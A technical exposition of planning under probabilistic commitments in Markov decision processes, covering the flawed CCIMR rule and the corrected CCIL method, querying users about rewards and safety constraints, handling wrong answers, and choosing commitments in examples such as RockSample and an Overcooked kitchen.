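For example, suppose an agent has promised to deliver a package with probability at least 0.5. It will end up in B or C with equal probability, and it can deliver from either. Delivering from C costs 0.95. Delivering from B costs 1 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, and the agent learns which only if it arrives in B. The average cost is 0.9 from B, less than from C, so the agent first plans to deliver from B and do nothing in C. This keeps the promise, because the agent reaches B with probability 0.5.

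Suppose the agent arrives in B and finds that the cost is 1. Delivering from C now appears to have a lower cost, so under the 2016 rule the agent switches to the plan "deliver from C and do nothing in B". This plan is consistent with the agent's actions so far and would also deliver with probability 0.5 if followed from the start. But the agent is in B, so it does nothing. If it had arrived in C, it would have learned nothing new and kept the first plan, under which it also does nothing in C. The agent therefore delivers only if it arrives in B and finds that the cost is 0, which has probability ½ × 0.1 = 0.05, a tenth of the 0.5 it committed to.

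The agent doesn't need to be dishonest for this to happen. It breaks its promise just by following the algorithm.

The mistake is in the second step of the proof. There, Pr(target | π) should be the probability of success given that the agent has ended up with plan π. The proof instead uses the probability that π would have if the agent had followed it from the start, as if the choice of π had nothing to do with where the agent went. In the example, the two are very different:

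| Last plan | Probability of ending up with it | Delivery rate if followed from the start | Delivery rate when it is the last plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliver from B | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Deliver from C | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent whose last plan is to deliver from C is always in B.

The proof would be correct if what the agent learns didn't depend on where chance takes it. If the agent learned the cost in B wherever it went, it would choose the same plan in both places and would always deliver in one of them. The gate robot that learns its reward before setting out also keeps its commitment. So does any agent that has promised to reach the target with certainty, because every place it can reach must then lead to the target, so it can't skip the work in one place and rely on doing it in another.

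The 2016 paper also describes the objective in two ways that are not equivalent. The linear program adds up the rewards over all the states the agent might be in at time t, but an earlier formula counts only the reward from the state it is actually in. The formula makes the problem worse, because whenever the agent revised its plan, it would gain by planning to make the delivery only in the place where it isn't, even if it learned the same things in both places.

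The paper's theorem that CCIMR never earns more than full lookahead also fails, for the same reason. In the delivery example, full lookahead has an average cost of 0.4275, while an agent using CCIMR has a cost of zero because it delivers only when delivery has no cost.

In 2015, Durfee and Singh sketched an extension that adds branches to the plan after an observation, one for each result the agent could have seen at that point. With these branches, the gate robot that learns its reward before setting out can now consider R1 and R2 together, go to X under one and to the gate under the other, and earn 6. But the extension does not fix the problem in the delivery example. An agent that finds a cost of 1 in B can still leave most of the work to C, and an agent in C has made no observation, so it adds no branches and leaves the work to B.

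### Keeping the probability that the old plan assigned

The corrected method is Commitment Constrained Iterative Lookahead (CCIL). Before the agent changes its plan, it calculates how likely the old plan is to reach the target from its current position. The new plan must be at least as likely to reach it from there. In the Bayesian version of 2020, the agent chooses a lookahead L and a number of steps I between revisions, with I no larger than L. It then proceeds as follows:

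1. Solve the lookahead program from the starting belief, with the promised probability ρ.
2. Follow the plan for I steps, updating the belief after each one.
3. Calculate ρₜ = Pr(S_T ∈ Φ | current belief, old plan).
4. Solve the lookahead program again from the current belief, with ρₜ in place of ρ, and go back to step 2.

Near the end, the agent shortens the lookahead to the number of steps left. After the deadline it drops the commitment constraint.

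In the example with states A to D, the first plan can rely entirely on B. An agent in B then has a requirement of 1, so it must take the action that leads to D, regardless of the reward. An agent in C has a requirement of 0 and can take whichever action gives more reward.

In the delivery example, the first plan delivers with probability 1 from B and 0 from C. An agent that finds a cost of 1 in B must still deliver, so it keeps its promise with probability 0.5. Its average cost is ½ × 0.9 = 0.45, the same as if it had never replanned.

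CCIL, however, always looks at least one step ahead, which gives the agent a better first plan. Under this plan, the agent delivers from B only if delivery is free, and from C with probability 0.9. The overall probability of delivery is 0.05 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.5, and the average cost falls to 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.4275. This plan also leaves most deliveries to C, but the agent adopts it before it knows where it will be, so it does deliver when it arrives in C.

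The proof that CCIL keeps the commitment averages over the beliefs b that the agent may hold at its first revision:

Pr(target) = Σ Pr(b) Pr(target | b, later plans)

≥ Σ Pr(b) Pr(target | b, first plan)

= Pr(target | first plan) ≥ ρ.

The probabilities Pr(b) are the same in both sums because the agent follows the first plan until it revises it. The first inequality holds because each new plan does at least as well as the one it replaces, starting from the belief at which the agent switches. Since this comparison holds separately for each belief, the agent cannot count work it would have done in a belief it did not reach.

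Step 4 normally has a solution, because the agent can continue with the old plan. This can fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the agent replans before reaching its lookahead boundary, because the new program uses a later boundary, which may exclude the old plan. Suppose we add one step before the start of the ten-location example, where a longer lookahead did worse. With L = 2, the first plan can still depend on whether the agent passed through location 1 or 2, and it earns 0.4. If the agent replans after one step, again with L = 2, the boundary moves to location 3 and the best new plan earns 0. The agent can avoid this loss by keeping the old plan unless the new one earns more.

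CCIL can also require more than the agent promised. Suppose the agent promised to deliver with probability 0.5, but its first plan delivers with probability 0.8 because it expected delivering to increase its reward. If it then learns that delivering would reduce its reward, CCIL still requires a probability of 0.8. The proof works with an average requirement of only 0.5, so the agent could multiply its requirement by 0.5 / 0.8 at the first revision, as long as it would use the same factor whatever it had learned.

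### One probability for each hypothesis

Without a prior, the agent cannot average over the hypotheses. In the 2017 version of CCIL, it calculates a separate probability for each hypothesis k still on its list:

p(k) = Pr(S_T ∈ Φ | current state, old plan, k).

The new plan must reach the target with probability at least p(k) under each of these hypotheses. For example, suppose a robot is heading to a switch that opens a gate with probability 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under another. The robot may change its plan only if the new one opens the gate with probability at least 0.9 under the first and at least 0.5 under the second. The proof is the same as before, applied to each hypothesis.

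The agent also updates its benchmarks. It compares the new plan with the most it could earn from its current state under each hypothesis while still reaching the target with probability p(k). Zhang and colleagues prove that this method keeps the commitment, but not that replanning reduces the largest regret.

In fact, replanning can increase it. Suppose chance takes an agent to B or C with equal probability, and the agent has made no promise and learns nothing on the way. It does one job, which pays as follows:

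| Job | Under the first reward function | Under the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job 1 in B | 1 | 0 |
| Job 2 in B | 0 | 1 |
| Job 1 in C | 1 | 0 |
| Job 2 in C | 0 | 3 |

The best plan from the start is to do job 1 in B and job 2 in C, which has a regret of 0.5 under both reward functions. But an agent that replans in B considers only B, where it minimizes its largest regret by tossing a fair coin. In C, it chooses job 1 with probability 0.25. Measured from the start, this behavior has a regret of 0.625 under both reward functions. The original plan has a large regret in B under one reward function, but this is offset by having no regret under that function in C. The agent ignores this when it replans.

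The Bayesian version avoids this problem when only the reward is uncertain. In that case, each revised plan earns at least as much on average as the plan it replaces, given what the agent knows at the time, so revising along the way earns at least as much on average as keeping the first plan.

### What replanning gains in tests

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested the Bayesian version on RockSample, a problem in which a rover collects rocks. A four-by-four grid contains four rocks, each equally likely to be good or bad, which makes 16 reward hypotheses. Sampling a good rock earns 1 and sampling a bad one loses 1. The rover can check a rock with a sensor that is right 90% of the time at the rock and 70% of the time from one cell away, but is no better than a guess from farther away. The rover is committed to leaving the grid within 15 steps with probability 1.

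| Lookahead | Replans | Expected reward | Time in seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | never | 0.00 | 4 |
| 3 | never | 0.60 | 23 |
| 4 | never | 0.90 | 113 |
| 1 | every step | 0.74 | 83 |
| 2 | every 2 steps | 1.31 | 132 |
| 2 | every step | 1.32 | 482 |
| 3 | every 3 steps | 1.34 | 634 |

The best possible reward is close to 1.5, since the rover has just enough time to deal with three rocks. When it looked two steps ahead and replanned every two steps, it earned 1.31 in 132 seconds. Without replanning, it earned at most 0.90, in 113 seconds, because looking five steps ahead ran out of memory. Replanning more often or looking further ahead took more than three times as long and made no statistically significant difference to the reward. On a two-by-two grid with two rocks, the rover earned 0.92 in 18 seconds when it looked four steps ahead and replanned every four steps. With a single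 plan that looked eight steps ahead, it earned 0.90 in 710 seconds.

The rover had committed to a probability of 1, so its requirement never changed. These tests therefore show how much replanning helps, but they don't test the difference between the 2016 rule and the corrected one.

The requirement does change in the 50-step version of Change Detection. The best single plan there earned 0.16 in 761 seconds, while an agent that looked four steps ahead and replanned at every step earned 0.28 in 16 seconds. With a six-step lookahead, the agent earned 0.31 in 33 seconds when it replanned every three steps, but only 0.13 when it replanned every six. Zhang and colleagues suggest that frequent replanning matters more here because new evidence arrives at every step, whereas a rover may go several steps without learning anything about the rocks.

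In the 2017 tests on the slippery maze, replanning reduced the largest regret when the lookahead was short. With a long lookahead it made no difference, because by the time the agent replanned, it had usually left the corridor where it could learn about the slippery cells.

The 2016 tests used the flawed rule. On a gate problem, CCIMR earned more than a fixed policy and less than full lookahead at every promised probability. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on the version of RockSample in which the rover has a series of deadlines for leaving and earns 1 for each step it stays:

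| Grid | Rocks | Steps | Fixed policy | CCIMR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 by 5 | 7 | 14 | 7.50 | 15.41 |
| 5 by 5 | 7 | 25 | 15.00 | 44.83 |
| 7 by 7 | 8 | 14 | 10.50 | 20.74 |
| 7 by 7 | 8 | 49 | 28.00 | 53.58 |

The largest problem took CCIMR 55 seconds, compared with 8 for the fixed policy. CCIMR's rewards may be higher than a rover that kept all its commitments could earn. The rover still meets the final deadline, because it promised to do so with certainty, but the rule may have let it miss the earlier ones. In the 25-step problem, a rover that met every deadline could earn at most 15 on average just for staying in the area, while one that met only the last could earn 25. So broken commitments could account for as much as 10 of the improvement of about 30, and the other 20 or so must come from the rocks.

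## Asking a person about the reward or the constraint

An agent that learns about its reward by working has to do some of the work before it knows what that work is worth. If someone else already knows, the agent can ask first. Suppose the gate robot cannot inspect, but can ask its owner whether the work at X is worth at least 5. If the owner says yes, the reward is R1, and the robot tosses its coin between the gate and X and earns 6. If the owner says no, the reward is R2, and the robot tosses its coin between the gate and Y and earns 4. These earnings equal the committed benchmarks, so the robot's largest regret falls from 1.8 to zero.

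### When an answer would change the plan

A question is worth asking only if some answer would change which policy the robot chooses among those that keep the commitment. Asking about the reward at the gate, for example, would be pointless. Even if that reward could be anything from 0 to 4, the robot would still go there exactly half the time, because it has promised to go that often and the reward at Z is at least as high.

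With a prior, the value of a question is

Σ_y Pr(y) max E[V(π) | y] − max E[V(π)],

where y runs over the possible answers and both maxima are over policies that keep the promise. If the promise must hold under each reward separately and the odds are even, the question about X is worth 5 − 3.5 = 1.5.

If R1 has a probability of 0.9, the question is worth only 5.8 − 5.5 = 0.3, because the robot would usually be right to choose X without asking. If answering bothers the owner as much as losing 0.5 in reward, a robot that maximizes expected value shouldn't ask. A minimax-regret robot would still ask, because it ignores the prior and prefers a regret of 0.5 to one of 1.8.

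Many systems instead ask the question that most reduces their uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues object in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) that this measure ignores what the agent will do with the answer. Suppose the reward at a fifth site is either 0 or 3, with equal probability. Asking about it removes as much uncertainty as asking about X, but the robot would never go there because the reward at Z is 4.

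Their language-model assistant asks only if the expected reward after the answer, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the expected reward of acting now. In household planning tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct an action afterward, the assistant often chose to act first. The gate robot can't rely on corrections, because it has time for only one job.

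### Questions about bounds

One answer is enough to tell R1 from R2, but a designer may know only a range for each reward. Regan and Boutilier then use *bound queries*. The agent asks "Is r(s, a) at least b?", and the answer raises the lower bound or lowers the upper one. A person who can't put a number on X can compare it with a gamble instead, such as a fair coin toss between two outcomes she knows well. If those outcomes are worth 0 and 10 and she likes X at least as much as the coin toss, X is worth at least 5.

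Suppose the gate robot knows that the gate pays 2 and Z pays 4, but only that X pays between 0 and 10 and Y between 0 and 6. Its minimax-regret policy is the same as before, with probabilities of 0.2 for X and 0.3 for Z, and a largest regret of 1.8. It can now ask about the midpoint of either range:

| Question | Minimax regret after a yes | Minimax regret after a no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is X worth at least 5? | 0.45 | 0.83 |
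| Is Y worth at least 3? | 1.62 | 1.20 |

The question about X is better whatever the answer. To find it this way, the robot has to solve a minimax-regret problem for every possible answer to every possible question, which takes too long in a large MDP. Regan and Boutilier therefore test two quick rules. The first, *halve largest gap*, asks about the reward with the widest range. The second, *current solution*, uses the minimax-regret policy f and the policy g that the imaginary adversary compares it with. It asks about the state and action with the largest value of

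max{f(s, a), g(s, a)} × Δ(s, a),

where Δ(s, a) is the width of the range. If neither policy ever takes an action, its reward can't affect the current regret, so this rule doesn't ask about it. Suppose the robot could also do a cleaning job worth between −20 and 3. The first rule would ask about cleaning, which has the widest range, although Z is always better. The second would not.

The second rule can still choose the worse question. In the example, two reward functions tie for the largest regret. If the adversary picks the one that favors X, the score is 0.5 × 10 = 5 for X and 0 for Y, so the robot asks about X. If the adversary picks the one that favors Y, the score is 0.5 × 6 = 3 for Y and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for X, so the robot asks about Y, which is the worse question.

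Regan and Boutilier tested both rules on 20 random MDPs, each with 50 unknown rewards, using a simulated user who answered every question correctly. With the current-solution rule, the agent found a nearly optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions on average, and reduced its minimax regret to zero in fewer than 100. It needed the extra questions to prove that its policy was good. At the end, the reward ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width. With the halve-largest-gap rule, the agent learned more about the reward, leaving only 15.6% of the width, but regret fell more slowly.

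On the problem with two servers and 900 rewards, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, when the agent had asked about only 12% of the rewards. When it planned for the worst case instead of for regret, its questions covered 68% of them.

These agents had made no commitment. When an agent has made one, both f and g have to keep it, so the agent asks fewer questions about work that the commitment leaves little time for.

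### Asking for permission

An agent may also be unsure which policies it is allowed to follow. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies a robot that has to turn off a switch in an office. The fastest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes require moving a box or opening a door, and the robot doesn't know whether its user would mind.

Each state is described by a list of *features*, such as the condition of the carpet and the position of each box. The robot may change free features but not locked ones. The remaining features are unknown, and the robot treats each of them as locked until the user permits the change. The linear program therefore sets x(s, a) = 0 for every state s in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. Each permission removes some of these constraints and adds policies to the permitted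 set, whereas an answer about the reward only changes which permitted policy is best.

The robot can ignore any feature that its best plan would never change. To find the others, it first plans as if it were free to change every unknown feature. If the best plan crosses the carpet, the carpet is relevant. The robot then plans again without crossing the carpet, finds that the new best plan moves a box and opens a door, and adds both to the list of relevant features. It repeats this with other combinations of relevant features ruled out until no new ones appear. In the office, this leaves out one box and one door. With four relevant features there are 16 combinations to check, but the algorithm can skip 11 because an earlier plan already covers them.

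The robot may interrupt the user once, to ask about at most k features. It already has one safe policy and wants a better one. Its regret for asking about a set Q is measured against the best other set of k features it could have asked about:

regret(Q) = max over π′ of [V(π′) − V(best safe policy if only the features in both Q and π′ are free)].

Here π′ ranges over the policies that are best for some combination of locked features and change at most k unknown features. The worst case for Q is that the user would have permitted exactly what π′ needs.

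For example, suppose the safe route is worth 0. Opening the door is worth 5, crossing the carpet 10, and opening the door and moving a box 11. Moving the box without opening the door is no use. The robot may ask about two features:

| Features in the question | Worst case | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box and door | only the carpet is free | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Carpet and box | only the box and door are free | 11 − 0 = 11 |
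| Carpet and door | only the box and door are free | 11 − 5 = 6 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door. A greedy rule that starts from the most valuable plan would ask about the box and the door, leaving the robot with no alternative plan if the user refused. In the table, the carpet route gives the first question a regret of 10. The algorithm can then skip evaluating every other question that omits the carpet, because each has a regret of at least 10.

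Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random six-by-six grids with ten carpets. The method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. The greedy rule did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few features, but fell behind as that number grew. When the robot could ask about nearly all the unknown features, even random questions worked well. A faster, approximate search may find less useful questions, but it can't make the robot unsafe, since the robot still changes only the features it knows it is free to change.

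### When no policy is safe yet

The robot may start without any safe way to reach the switch. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) gives the robot a prior probability that each feature is free and lets it ask about one feature at a time. The aim is to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average. A safe policy must also reach the goal states with at least a given occupancy. This linear constraint has the same form as a commitment, so a provider can also use the method to find out whether it can keep a commitment without doing anything forbidden.

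Suppose every route to the switch requires the robot to open a door and then either cross a carpet or move a box. The two possible plans are {door, carpet} and {door, box}, and no safe policy exists if each plan contains a locked feature. The two *irreducible infeasible sets* are {door} and {carpet, box}. These are the minimal sets of features that block every plan when all their members are locked. If each of these sets contains a free feature, a safe policy exists.

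The robot therefore has two lists to work through, and each answer may make progress on one of them. It scores a feature φ by

Pr(φ is free) × (share of blocking sets that contain φ) + Pr(φ is locked) × (share of plans that contain φ),

counting only the sets and plans that earlier answers have not settled. If the door is free with probability 0.5, and the carpet and box with probability 0.6 each, the door scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 and the other two score 0.5. The robot asks about the door first and needs 1.7 questions on average, which is the minimum. If it started with the features of the plan most likely to be safe, it would ask about the carpet or the box first and need 2.24.

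The score works less well when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the door is free with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, the robot still asks about the door first and needs 2.71 questions on average. A second rule estimates how many questions will remain after each answer, using the probability that a safe policy exists. With this rule, the robot asks about the carpet first and then, if the carpet is locked, about the box, and it needs 2.09 questions on average.

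On grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy, and the second came slightly closer. Computing the best strategy took 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, far longer than either rule took. Simpler rules did well only when most features were likely to be free or most were likely to be locked.

Zhang and colleagues assume that permission to change one feature reveals nothing about whether the robot may change another. If one person owns all the boxes in an office, a robot that makes this assumption will still ask about each box separately.

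Some constraints don't divide neatly into features. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an algorithm that requests demonstrations to learn constraints over continuous states. The algorithm doesn't need anyone to demonstrate a violation, which is important if violations are dangerous.

### What questions cost

*Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an agent subtract a penalty for asking each question from the question's value, ask the question with the highest positive result, and act when no result is positive. This can make an agent stop asking too soon. If the only good route needs both a door and a carpet, permission for just one of them doesn't change the plan, so each question has no value by itself, even though the two together may be very valuable. The 2018 paper's questions avoid this problem by covering several features at once,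 and the 2020 scores avoid it by counting partial progress.

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simpler signal. Its agent has a fixed budget of questions and asks one when its learning stalls or gets worse. This method doesn't require a model of the value of an answer, but an agent with a single shift and a deadline may have no learning curve to monitor.

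The effort of answering also depends on how the agent asks. In Anand and Saisubramanian's *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a robot can ask for approval, a correction, a ranking or a demonstration. Each format requires a certain amount of effort from the person and has a certain probability of getting a response. The robot chooses the format and the states to ask about. In four simulated problems, it avoided side effects as well as or better than the other methods tested. It learned the most per question from corrections, but a person has to watch it constantly to give them.

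Choosing questions well can more than halve the number needed. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), an agent needed an estimated 958 random questions to predict a person's preferences with 10% error. It needed 563 when it chose questions by how informative they were and 413 with a new rule called Boundary Lookahead.

### Wrong answers

Suppose the gate robot's owner answers the question about X wrongly 20% of the time. If the robot always believes the answer, its expected regret is 0.2 × 5 = 1 under R1 and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 under R2. Both are lower than the 1.8 it can guarantee without asking. But if the robot knows only that the answer may be wrong, not how often, it can't rule out either reward, and its guaranteed regret stays at 1.8.

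With even prior odds, a robot that uses Bayes' rule gains 0.7 from an answer that is right 80% of the time, compared with 1.5 from one that is always right. Asking three times and taking the majority raises the accuracy from 80% to about 90%, but only if the errors are independent. An owner who has misunderstood the question will probably repeat the mistake.

Wrong answers about the reward can also break a promise that holds only on average. A robot that goes to X after a yes and to the gate after a no opens the gate half the time if the answers are correct. But if the owner always says yes under R1 and wrongly says yes 40% of the time under R2, the robot opens the gate on only 30% of shifts. Deciding by coin toss, regardless of the answer, avoids this. It is worse if the owner wrongly gives permission, because the robot does something forbidden while following its rules exactly.

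Methods that discard hypotheses are especially vulnerable to false answers. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent keeps only the reward functions that fit every answer, one false answer permanently removes the true reward function. They instead group the answers into batches and keep any reward function that agrees with enough answers in each batch. With batches of ten and an allowance for two errors, it has to agree with at least eight. The true reward function then survives as long as no batch contains more than two false answers.

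Xie and colleagues tested the method with a program that simulated the person and gave a fixed share of false answers. On a walking task where the true reward function leads to a score of 473, the method scored 459 with no errors and 417 with 30% errors, while a standard method's score fell from 444 to 277. In these comparisons, they set the allowance for errors equal to the actual error rate, which a real designer wouldn't know. In a separate test with 20% errors, an allowance of 30% did little harm, but an allowance of zero made the results much worse.

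People also answer badly because they can't attend to everything at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has a robot work out from earlier demonstrations which features the person neglected, then ask about those features and tell the person what to look at. In simulation, asking about the neglected features improved the results by 13% on average after five questions. In a study with 12 people, both the choice of questions and the explanations helped the robot recover the reward, but the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In the simulations, when the robot wrongly put a feature on the list, it discarded good information and started from a worse estimate. The explanations also had a drawback when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature. The explained questions helped at first, but results later declined because the answers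 didn't show how to weigh that feature against the others.

### A true reward that is not on the list

A correct answer can mislead an agent whose list of candidate rewards omits the true one. Suppose the work is really worth 6 at X, nothing at Y and 9 at Z, values that match neither R1 nor R2. The owner correctly says that X is worth at least 5. The robot concludes that R1 is true, divides its time between the gate and X, and calculates a regret of zero. It earns 4, when it could have earned 5.5. If it hadn't asked, it would have used its mix of X and Z and earned 4.9.

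Ranges are safer than a short list in this case, because "at least 5" then implies nothing about Z. But they take more questions to narrow down, and they can exclude the truth. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* compares two models of a person's reward. A flexible model kept improving as answers came in, while a linear one stopped improving when its error was still above 10%. More questions can't correct a model that is unable to represent the true reward.

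The usual rules for choosing questions also make this mistake hard to discover. Under both R1 and R2, Z is worth less than 5, so asking about it has no value according to the robot's model. Yet an answer of yes would show that the list is wrong. Xie and colleagues, for example, ask only questions on which the remaining hypotheses disagree, and their guarantee assumes that the initial set contains the truth. A designer who doubts the list could reserve a few questions for points on which all the hypotheses agree. If an answer rules out every hypothesis, the gate robot can still keep its promise by following its original plan.

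*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) makes the same assumption about constraints. Its agent learns a user's hidden requirements from comments on its actions, searching a finite set of candidates that must include the real requirements. Similarly, the office robot treats every unknown feature as locked, but this protects only the features in its model. If the model doesn't include noise, the robot may wake someone on a route that is safe by every feature in the model, and it will never ask whether it may make noise there.

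## Choosing which commitment to make

The gate robot's promise of 0.5 has been fixed until now. Suppose instead that the robot and the recipient can choose the deadline T and the probability p, and want to earn as much as possible between them. Let v_P(T, p) be the most the provider can earn while keeping the commitment, and v_R(T, p) the most the recipient can expect to earn by planning around it. For Zhang and colleagues, the best commitment is the one that solves

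max v_P(T, p) + v_R(T, p), over all feasible T and p.

Adding the two values makes sense only if both agents care about the total and measure reward in the same unit.

### Why a moderate promise can be best

As p rises, fewer policies keep the promise, so v_P falls at a constant or increasing rate. The recipient gains because it can count on the gate more often.

Suppose the recipient can wait at the gate, which earns it 6 if the gate opens and nothing if it doesn't, or take a detour that earns 0.5. Waiting is worth 6p on average, so the recipient waits if p is above 1/12. Each plan's value is linear in p, and the recipient uses whichever plan is best at that p, so the graph of v_R is made of straight pieces that get steeper as p rises. It never goes down, as long as an open gate is never worse for the recipient than a shut one.

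If the robot can inspect and has to keep its promise only on average, the values are:

| Promised probability | Robot | Recipient | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 0.6 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 8.5 |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 8.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

A promise of 0.1 is worse than no promise, because the robot gives up 0.4 and the recipient gains only 0.1. The best promise is 0.5, where the graph of the robot's value bends.

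Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any deadline, some best promise is either at such a bend or at one end of the feasible range. As p rises between two bends, the provider loses reward at a constant rate while the recipient gains at a constant or rising rate. So if raising p a little improves the total, raising it further keeps improving the total until the next bend. The agents therefore need to compare only a few probabilities for each deadline. The proof assumes the provider knows its own MDP, but it also covers a provider that plans with full lookahead, since the belief MDP has a single known reward function.

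The best promise also depends on how well the provider can plan. A gate robot that cannot inspect earns 5 − 3p. Once p is above 1/12, each increase in p lowers the robot's reward by half as much as it raises the recipient's, so the best promise is certainty (p = 1), which gives a total of 8, compared with 5.5 for no promise. A robot that can inspect has better uses for its time, so it should promise less.

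### The Windy L-Maze

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues measured joint reward in the small maze where they compared three readings of a promise. Two corridors meet at a corner, where a strong wind blows in through an open door. The recipient starts three cells from the corner. It earns 0.1 for each step it stays at its starting point and 3 for each step in the corner, but its moves toward the corner succeed only 10% of the time against the wind. The provider starts four cells from the corner in the other corridor. It can reach the corner by step 4 at the earliest, and entering it shuts the door permanently. A run lasts ten steps.

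If the provider leaves its starting point, it gives up 0.1 per step. It then earns nothing under the first of its three equally likely reward functions, loses 1 to 4 per step under the second, and gains 1 to 4 per step under the third. The provider planned for each commitment using full lookahead.

| Provider's behavior | Door shut with probability | Provider | Recipient | Published total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
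| Only predicts what it will do | 1/3 | 9.17 | 4.33 | 13.50 |
| Shuts the door above all else | 1 | 4.90 | 10.61 | 15.51 |
| Promises 0.6 | 0.6 | 9.06 | 6.84 | 15.90 |
| Promises 0.7 | 0.7 | 8.62 | 7.79 | 16.41 |
| Promises 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.38 | 8.73 | 15.61 |

The two values for 0.8 add up to 16.11, so the published total of 15.61 is probably a misprint. Either way, 0.7 is the best of the three promises.

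A slightly weaker promise would have been better still. Without a promise, the provider shuts the door only under the third reward function, so the probability of shutting it is 1/3. The provider can raise this to 2/3 by also shutting the door under the first reward function, which loses it only 0.04 for each extra 0.1 of probability. Above 2/3, it also has to walk down the corridor under the second, and it loses 1.24 for each extra 0.1. The recipient gains about 0.94 for each extra 0.1 in both ranges, so the best promise is 2/3, with a total of about 16.5.

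### Gate Control

Zhang and colleagues (2016) chose a commitment for the gate problem with an approaching enemy. The robot can reach two switches. One opens the gate 70% of the time, but at each step the enemy's approach has a 20% chance of lowering the reward there by 3. The other works only half the time but stays almost as safe as before. The user on the other side must decide whether to wait for the gate or take a longer way round. Because the enemy might detect their messages, the robot and the user agree on one promise beforehand and don't communicate after that.

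Zhang and colleagues tried each deadline with probabilities in steps of 0.02. The best deadline was step 4 for all three planning methods. The best probability was 0.62 with full lookahead, and 0.5 with both a fixed policy for the mean reward and CCIMR, although the flaw in CCIMR makes its result less reliable. Full lookahead probably allows the stronger promise because the robot can plan to open the gate mainly when doing so loses little. For the gate robot with an inspection, learning weakened the best promise, so better planning can change the choice in either direction.

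### Agreeing without sharing everything

In both experiments, the researchers knew both agents' MDPs. In practice, each agent may know only its own. The provider can at least find the bends in its own value, and Zhang and colleagues give a search for doing so. For each deadline, the provider computes the highest feasible probability, then its value at both ends of the range and in the middle. If the middle value is exactly halfway between the other two, the graph is straight there, because it can never bend upward. Otherwise, the provider splits the range in two and repeats the test on each half. (Halving never lands exactly on a bend at 2/3, so a program needs a small tolerance to stop.)

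The provider then offers the recipient a short list of commitments, each with the value it would have for the provider. The recipient adds its own value to each and picks the one with the highest total. The provider writes the list because only it knows which commitments are feasible. It doesn't know the recipient's MDP, but it has several candidate MDPs, each with a probability, and wants its offers to suit as many of them as possible.

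Checking every possible list takes too long, so the provider adds one offer at a time, always the one that raises the expected total most. An offer adds less to a longer list than it would to a shorter one, so a list of two offers built this way is guaranteed to achieve at least 75% of the best possible value, and a list of five at least 67%. In tests, the lists came much closer to the best possible value than these guarantees require.

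Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. A chef chops a tomato and puts it on a plate for a waiter to deliver, but the chef also has to watch a pot that may boil, and the waiter has to look after a customer. The chef promises a deadline and a probability that the tomato will be ready by then. For each deadline, there were on average 4.9 bends to check, compared with 28 probabilities on an evenly spaced grid of similar quality.

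They scored the results on a scale from 0, where the two agents never cooperate on the tomato, to 100, where a central planner sees everything and controls both. The best single commitment scored 99.9, a list of two offers 99.6, a list of five 99.8, and a random commitment 14.5. One well-chosen deadline and probability were enough for nearly perfect coordination in this kitchen.

### How the recipient fills in the gaps

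The commitment fixes the probability at only one time step. The recipient also needs to know what may happen before and after that step, but the provider often cannot say because it will revise its plan as it learns. The recipient therefore usually assumes the least favorable timing, in which the gate stays shut until the deadline, opens then with probability p, and otherwise never opens.

If the gate opens early, this assumption may lead the recipient to a worse plan than it could have had. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement*, prove a limit on that loss:

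loss ≤ (value with the gate always open) − (value with the gate always shut).

The right side is the gate's value to the recipient. The proof assumes that the gate changes at most once, is open at the deadline with exactly the promised probability, and doesn't open after the deadline. It combines three facts. First, a recipient whose gate opens early can act as if it were still shut, so it earns at least what it expected. Second, the recipient expected at least as much as it could earn with the gate always shut, because it could have ignored the gate. Third, no recipient can earn more than it could with the gate always open.

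An example from the 2023 article by Zhang and colleagues reaches this limit. A corridor has cells 0 to 9, with a gate between cells 0 and 1. The recipient starts in cell 3 and loses 1 per step until it reaches either end. The provider has promised that the gate will be open at step 6, so the recipient sets off for the far end, six steps away. The gate opens at step 2, but by then the recipient is in cell 5 and the far end is closer. It loses 6, when it could have lost 3 by walking left. It would also lose 3 if the gate were always open and 6 if it were always shut, so the gate is worth 3, the same as the avoidable loss.

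### Promises to keep a gate open

A provider can also promise to preserve a condition that already holds. For instance, a cleaning robot may promise not to close a door that someone else needs open. It can clean elsewhere first, but opening other doors may cause a draft that blows this one shut. The provider must ensure that the door is open at time T with probability at least p, which is the same linear constraint as before.

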